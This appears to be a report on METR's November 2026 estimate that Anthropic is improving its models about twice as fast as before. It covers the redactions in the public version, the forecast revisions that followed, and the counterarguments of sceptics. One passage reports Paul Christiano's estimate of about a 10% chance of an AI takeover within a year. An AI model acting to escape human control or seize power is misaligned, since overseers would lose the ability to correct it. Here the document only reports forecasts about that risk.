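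The Jacobian conjecture, the best known of the problems on METR's lists that AI helped to solve, dates from 1939. It claims that, under a certain condition, one set of polynomial formulas can always reverse the effect of another. The mathematician Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and it had been unresolved for almost 90 years when Alpöge and Claude Fable found their counterexample.

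The counterexample is far stronger evidence of research ability than a rise in the number of papers, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only help with routine problems. But METR credits Alpöge as well as Claude, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

Mathematics also lacks several of the difficulties that stopped the agents in the shadow evaluations. The Jacobian conjecture is a precise statement, mathematicians already agreed it was important, and anyone can check a counterexample by calculation. The agents, however, had to decide which data would answer a vague question and whether a negative result was worth publishing. Testing each idea for a proof also doesn't require a cluster of chips, so faster mathematics doesn't show that AI companies could overcome a shortage of computing power.

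Such results are therefore most informative about the parts of AI research where a computer can check success, such as making training code faster. These may be a large part of the work. METR also warns that the simple instructions behind many AI discoveries can hide human expertise, because people still choose the problems, train the models and verify the results. In one example, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model.

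### Better measurements

Several proposals from 2026 would make the sceptics' claims easier to test. In June, Epoch AI presented a list of research tasks meant to track which parts of AI research people still do. If Lambert is right, tasks with a clear score should move up the automation scale quickly, while planning and choosing experiments stay near the bottom.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how automation changes a company from the inside, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff. Records of researchers' time would help check Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. They could also show whether people are moving from writing code to supervising agents, in which case supervision might become the next bottleneck.

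Outsiders can measure some effects without a company's cooperation. In July, Epoch AI reported signs of uplift in the public code repository for OpenAI's Codex. Anyone can repeat the analysis because the code is public, but it covers only a small part of OpenAI's work and leaves out the experiments used to train its models.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. This would be the most direct test of whether research judgement is improving. If the newer agents still abandon good ideas after a few hours, Lambert's case will be stronger. If they start getting papers accepted, the sceptics will have to rely more on the argument that chips and experiments limit the pace of progress.

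## METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

Until autumn 2026, estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic came from the company itself or from outsiders using the few figures it had published. METR then spent almost three months examining the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current acceleration was due to AI. This is the best outside evidence so far that AI speeds up the development of new models as a whole and not only single tasks, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version.

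### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

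Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, but did receive their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates matter because outsiders see a model only when a company releases it, and by then it may already have been helping to build its successor.

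The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

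Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help its rivals. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how many were necessary for safety.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

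METR's record gives some reason to trust its reading of the redacted evidence. Its 2025 trial measured a slowdown from AI, and in May 2026 it criticised Anthropic for relying on a weak staff survey. Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. The team is therefore unlikely to have wanted to believe in a large speed-up at the outset, but it could still have misread the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

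### Twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong comments that includes redrawn versions of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

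The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

One of these assumptions is about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Suppose a new model solves 95% of a benchmark and its predecessor solved 90%. How much the new model has improved depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the rest, which the percentages alone don't show. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would have meant hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

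This problem gets worse as models approach the top scores on the available tests, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks. METR has had the same difficulty with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its later progress look too fast and support the lower estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor guide to real ability and support the higher estimate.

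How much progress has sped up depends on the earlier pace. If an index now rises by 28 points a year, it is rising twice as fast as before if it used to gain 14, but only 1.4 times as fast if it used to gain 20. METR lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 as one reason its conclusion could be too high.

The unreleased models' scores continued along the steeper line, which makes it much less likely that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then carried on at its old rate, rather than becoming permanently faster. Mythos Preview scored much better than earlier models, and Mowshowitz accepts that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump.

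However, a jump and a faster rate could both have occurred. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fitted the later points quite well. Assuming a ten-week delay before the new model affected research, the line was 1.69 times as steep. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has only recently reached twice its old pace and that its pace for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the old one.

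| Analysis | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

Most of the METR team agreed on the figure of about 2. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The overall judgement draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index, so readers can't confirm it from the public data. The public data support some acceleration at Anthropic, since even the lowest estimate is above 1, but they don't show whether the speed-up is modest or very large.

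### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It had Anthropic's own figures, which outsiders lack. Training runs had also been growing throughout the earlier period, so continued growth at the same rate would only sustain the earlier pace.

Before the assessment, this had been one of the main alternative explanations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, and that progress might slow once computation returned to its usual trend. METR's finding makes that explanation less likely. But dprkay wonders whether METR meant only that computation hadn't begun to double faster, in which case a single unusually large model could still explain the progress.

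METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, was due to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says METR's reasons were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Brinsa describes one of the public interviews, in which a researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI the staff test many more. Running more experiments is a plausible way for AI to speed up model development, and a more direct one than producing more code. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

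In other interviews, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. By dprkay's count, 2 of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Hiring would explain the acceleration only if the research staff had begun to grow faster than before, or if the new people were unusually good.

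METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's model-development work as late as February 2026, by the company's own index of automation, and most of the rise in code per engineer also came after the end of 2025. AI is therefore unlikely to have caused most of a change that began in October 2025. By October 2026 the company was using much stronger models for much more of the work, so AI could have become the main reason the faster pace continued.

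### A late arrival of reasoning models

The most serious public challenge to METR's attribution is that the public index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024. The argument appears in a comment added after the assessment to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of short posts. OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 acceleration, which came with reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nobody attributed it to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

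Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024, but they showed one of about the same size in late 2025. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company's progress doubled in speed once, and Anthropic's faster pace would not show that AI was speeding up research.

The size of the effect fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models had improved roughly two to three times as fast as scores for other models, enough to account for all of METR's doubling. The dates fit less well, since Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. So nostalgebraist's explanation holds only if the larger gains did not come until Anthropic expanded this kind of training.

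METR could agree with much of nostalgebraist's view, because it also thinks non-AI causes were important in late 2025. They disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. If the new training method raised Anthropic's pace once and has kept it there, AI's contribution could be much smaller than 80%. METR saw internal measurements of reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. This is some evidence against nostalgebraist's view, but readers can't examine those measurements.

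### From a doubling to a figure for AI

METR's two judgements can be combined to estimate how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. A pace of 2 is an increase of 1 over the old pace. If the causes add together and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74 and the other causes contribute a factor of 2^0.2 = 1.15.

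| Overall pace | AI's part if causes add | AI's part if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The choice between adding and multiplying matters little compared with the uncertainty about the overall pace. The 80% figure is also a guess. If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, its contribution would be a factor of between 1.41 and 1.5.

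These figures approximate the progress multiplier, because METR compares Anthropic's progress with its past pace, not with the pace it would have today without AI. If research has got harder and growth in staff and chips hasn't fully made up for this, progress without AI would now be slower than it used to be, and the true multiplier would be higher than the figures in the table.

By METR's central figures, AI's contribution at Anthropic was ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario has AI multiplying the pace of software progress by 1.9 at the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of all progress, that multiplies the overall pace by 1.45. METR's overall figure of 1.8 would require a software multiplier of 2.6, which the scenario reaches only in early 2027. Mowshowitz also puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. But if Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.4-fold, the software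 multiplier would be about 1.6 and the company would be behind the scenario.

A doubling also implies a much larger speedup for individual researchers. Cotra reasons that if training computation is growing no faster than before, software progress has to be 2 to 3 times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the 12 from the staff polls. The agreement isn't strong evidence, since her calculation allows a wide range and the polls were informal.

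Redwood Research's formula gives a lower labour speed-up of about 4x for an AI-driven pace of 1.74 to 1.8. That matches the median answer in Anthropic's March poll, but is still far above the 1.55x that Greenblatt thought likely at the time. Better models since March could explain part of the difference, but if METR is right, Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low.

### Whether chips have held research back

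If AI did cause most of the acceleration, the result also rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report*. In those versions, extra research labour makes little difference unless computation also grows faster. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed even though its training computation had not begun to grow faster.

Weaker bottlenecks are still possible. If labour and computation start with equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, quadrupling labour with computation fixed raises effective research effort 1.6-fold, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. A company in this position would see large early gains and could still be close to the limit. Davidson also points out that many algorithmic improvements may depend on training at ever larger scales, and Anthropic's training runs were still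 growing.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be one of the assessment's most important findings, but Anthropic redacted the details, so the public can't tell whether METR had good evidence that there were no bottlenecks or simply saw no sign of them.

### Anthropic's August report and its private version

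Anthropic had given its own estimate on 14 August, in a 186-page risk report covering February to July. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga reports that Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered all of its models' gains.

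METR also read the private version, where Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thinks Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as about two rather than less than two.

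The public statement was accurate, since Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But a reader could have taken the statement to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR's criticism is fair because a speed-up of almost 2 has very different implications from one of 1.2, and Anthropic knew its own estimate was close to 2.

The factor of 2 also appears in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI that has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold. It must see or expect capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently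 meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

Her reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right. The threshold requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause of the increase, so AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. But the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained earlier rate, so if Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was unusually slow, doubling that pace might not be enough.

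Alongside the assessment, METR published a more cautious review of the risk report's section on automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, even if they had already crossed the early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. Fast research does not by itself make the current models dangerous.

Other published estimates rose over the same months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in its documentation for a smaller Haiku model. Adding newer internal models brought the figure to about 1.9. One would expect this rise if progress had stayed fast, but it also shows how much a few more data points can change the estimate.

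### The public index

If a leading company has doubled its pace, the best public scores might also rise faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its public index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is close to Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year on its internal index, though points on the two indexes may not be exactly equivalent.

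The public trend showed no clear second doubling. If the best score had risen by 14 points in the first of those two years and 28 in the second, the average rise would have been 21 points a year. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind OpenAI for much of the period. A company that is catching up can improve quickly without raising the public record until it takes the lead, and nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic took the lead only recently. Another explanation is that companies held back their best models, so the public record lagged behind what their researchers were using.

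In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI found that the new score was above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later.

The November scores fit METR's finding, but two models released within days of each other can't establish a new trend. The best public score should reach about 202 by November 2027 if it keeps rising at close to 28 points a year, or 188 if it rises at 14. That gap is large enough that the public index should help show whether the acceleration extends beyond one company, but the index won't show how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

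No one has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR's estimate of 1.4 across all developers is therefore the better guide to the whole field, even if 1.9 is right for Anthropic.

### Benchmark gains and real research

METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Reports of the assessment often dropped this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simply reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

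Tuning to benchmarks could make scores rise faster than ability, but only if the amount of tuning increases, because constant tuning would raise old and new scores equally. If tuning had added nothing to Anthropic's scores in October 2025 but 5 points a year later, 24 of the 29 points gained would reflect greater ability, and the pace would be 1.6 times the earlier one instead of 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes heavily for its internal tests. METR suggested that other companies tune more than Anthropic, which would be evidence against this, but that is only one of METR's two explanations, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

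Even real gains on tests may not carry over to research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores with the length of task that AI completes in practice at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

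Naam is criticizing these extrapolations, not METR's assessment. A large gap between performance on tests and in practice doesn't rule out an acceleration, because both could be improving twice as fast as before. The slower growth inside OpenAI is stronger evidence against expecting the feedback loop to strengthen in step with benchmark scores, since AI has to do real work to help with research. But the data cover only four months and come from OpenAI, not Anthropic.

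METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" in this area and thought such contributions could come soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore came mostly from people using AI.

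## How forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward three times in 2026. It responded to new benchmark results in April, changed its method in August, and responded in November to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Faster time horizons in April

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

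The four main reasons they gave all concerned time horizons. METR's updated measurements showed faster growth, and three new models had kept up with the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

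The shorter doubling time probably mattered more than the lower horizon requirement. If doublings are steady, lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. If ten doublings remained, shortening each from 5.5 months to 4 would save 15 months. The lower requirement also shows a weakness in the method, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs and a forecaster can change the requirement threefold after seeing one good model.

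Others reacted similarly to Opus 4.6. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Its author no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also forecast faster progress in 2026 than its author had previously expected. The author had expected time horizons on easily checked coding tasks to be about 4 times METR's figure, and now put them at about 20 times. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, however, time horizons seemed to be a half to a third of METR's figure.

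### Extrapolating uplift in August

By August, the forecasters wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing how long a task an Automated Coder could do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up coding. The forecasters preferred uplift because they had a clearer idea of what it would be for an Automated Coder than of how long its tasks could be.

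Their simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The part above 1 is what AI adds. The time to the Automated Coder is then:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift is 2x now, that the part of it above 1x doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder requires 20x. The part above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If uplift is 1.04x now, that part has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months, and moves the date to spring 2030.

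| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.2 | late 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | autumn 2028 |

Raising the required uplift to 32x, the figure in the forecasters' full model, delays the date by less than four months. The starting uplift matters far more, and it is hardest to measure when it is close to 1x. No trial so far could distinguish an uplift of 1.04x from one of 1.08x, but the formula puts their dates five months apart. The 1.04x figure comes from the new developers in METR's second trial. Its confidence interval includes 1x, and in this formula an uplift that starts at 1x never grows.

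Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought its trial had missed the tasks where AI helped most. His figure of 2x was a compromise between METR's results, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research labour as a whole.

The doubling time also depends on what staff believe. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gave about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. The doubling time would be unaffected if staff had overstated AI's contribution threefold in both surveys, but it would be too short if they exaggerated more in the later one,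 which is quite possible when people have just received an exciting new model.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. I give this agreement less weight because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views anyway.

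In the August update, Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than the simple formula gives, partly because the full model shortens the doubling time as AI takes over more of the coding. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

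The forecasters also graded *AI 2027* again and put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, up from about 65% in February. Some of the change may come from grading a different list of predictions. The forecasters dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, but also the computing forecasts for late 2025, which had mostly done well. Uplift was still far behind the scenario. The scenario was also wrong in predicting that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

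### November and the Superhuman AI Researcher

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This is close to the 1.74 implied by a doubled pace with 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August simulations, the most aggressive of the three sets, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

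All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

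| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | late 2027 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson, if a software intelligence explosion happens | some time in 2027 |
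| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

To get the earliest date, the forecasters kept only the simulations from their full model that matched METR's estimate and looked at when those reached the milestone. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt that, since Claude Opus 4.8 abandoned approaches within hours, although Anthropic's internal models may be better. When the forecasters also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates got later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

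The other methods are simpler but not independent of one another, because several use Anthropic's data or its staff's reports. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the forecasters acknowledged that little public evidence supports the 80% share or the 1.7x figure based on it.

### Behind *AI 2027* in August, ahead in November

The November update put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, less than three months earlier, the same forecasters had judged events to be behind the scenario. The two assessments can both be right because the August grade averaged many quantities, including benchmarks and revenue, while the November comparison covered only how much AI speeds up progress.

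The forecasters also had a new source for that quantity. In August they relied on trials and staff surveys, and Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x. Even if that uplift had applied to all research work, progress would be only 1.31 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula. Three more months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate would bring uplift to 2.5x and progress to 1.44 times. So most of the move to 1.7 came from a higher estimate of how much AI was already helping, rather than from growth since August.

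METR's evidence also came from one company. That makes it suitable for comparison with *AI 2027*, which follows a single leading company, but it is less informative about the field as a whole, where METR estimated the pace at only 1.4.

The size of the lead depends on how one converts the scenario's numbers, because *AI 2027* gives multipliers for software progress only. The forecasters used a model to reproduce the scenario's overall trend, and 凤凰网 reports that the modeled trend reaches an overall multiplier of 1.7 in about April 2027. If software instead accounts for a fixed half of progress, 1.7 corresponds to a software multiplier of 2.4, which the scenario reaches early in 2027, and the lead shrinks to perhaps three months. The forecasters' date is probably later because it includes the time needed to train a new model with the improvements.

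On other measures, the scenario is still far ahead of actual progress. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, the time horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 114 times as long as Google's. A company could be ahead of the scenario in how much AI helps its researchers but well behind it in how long AI can work alone.

### Those who expected faster progress

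Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave one of the most alarming forecasts. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), his main reason is a feedback loop in which AI automates more of AI development, quickly increasing both the quantity and the quality of the labour that goes into it.

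Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He described the risk as closer to 10% than to 1%, so the figure is a rough judgement rather than a model's output. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). This was a large change for Patel, who recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness.

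METR's assessment was part of the reason, and so was AI's progress in mathematics. AI won a gold medal at a competition for school pupils in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain it.

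Patel's example is the transformer, which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at an AI company, believes people could have invented two years earlier by combining known ideas. If so, an AI that kept trying combinations might find the next improvement of that size. But the right ideas are easier to pick out in hindsight. An AI searching in 2015 would also have had to try the combinations that didn't work, and each trial takes computing time, which a mathematical argument mostly doesn't require.

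Earlier in 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to do AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. In his newsletter, Import AI, he cited the fast growth of time horizons. His forecast allows one more year than the AI Futures Project's November forecast and fits the project's August forecasts better.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had assumed since early in the year that AI research would be automated, but was unsure how much this would matter. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball starts from Amodei's statement that companies make their algorithms about four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might raise that to 40 times, which Ball considers unlikely, to 8 times, or only to 4.8 times. They might also find no new gains and only reach the same ones sooner.

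These figures are closer together when expressed as doublings per year. Fourfold is two doublings, eightfold is three and fortyfold is 5.3. Compared with the fourfold case, software progress would be 1.5 times as fast in the eightfold case and 2.7 times as fast in the fortyfold case. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7x for overall progress corresponds to about 2.4x for software if software is half of progress. If METR is right, Anthropic was already close to the outcome Ball had considered unlikely.

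Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but that people should have made many of them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same thing. His criticism is partly fair, but outsiders had good reason to wait for someone else to check, because the companies have an interest in the answer and METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey.

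### Those who did not

Tadepalli first endorsed most of METR's findings but then became less convinced. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computation for experiments as its past trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula, with no extra help from AI. It would also make sense for a company to give its researchers more chips if they had become more productive because of AI. AI would then be an indirect cause of the extra experiments, and it would be hard to say how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from the added computation.

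Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that METR's conclusion seems to require. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computation for experiments, than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computation, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

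This question is better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would give up. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out whatever that model contributed. It also concerns OpenAI, whereas METR studied Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was probably higher than 1.3x, though not by much.

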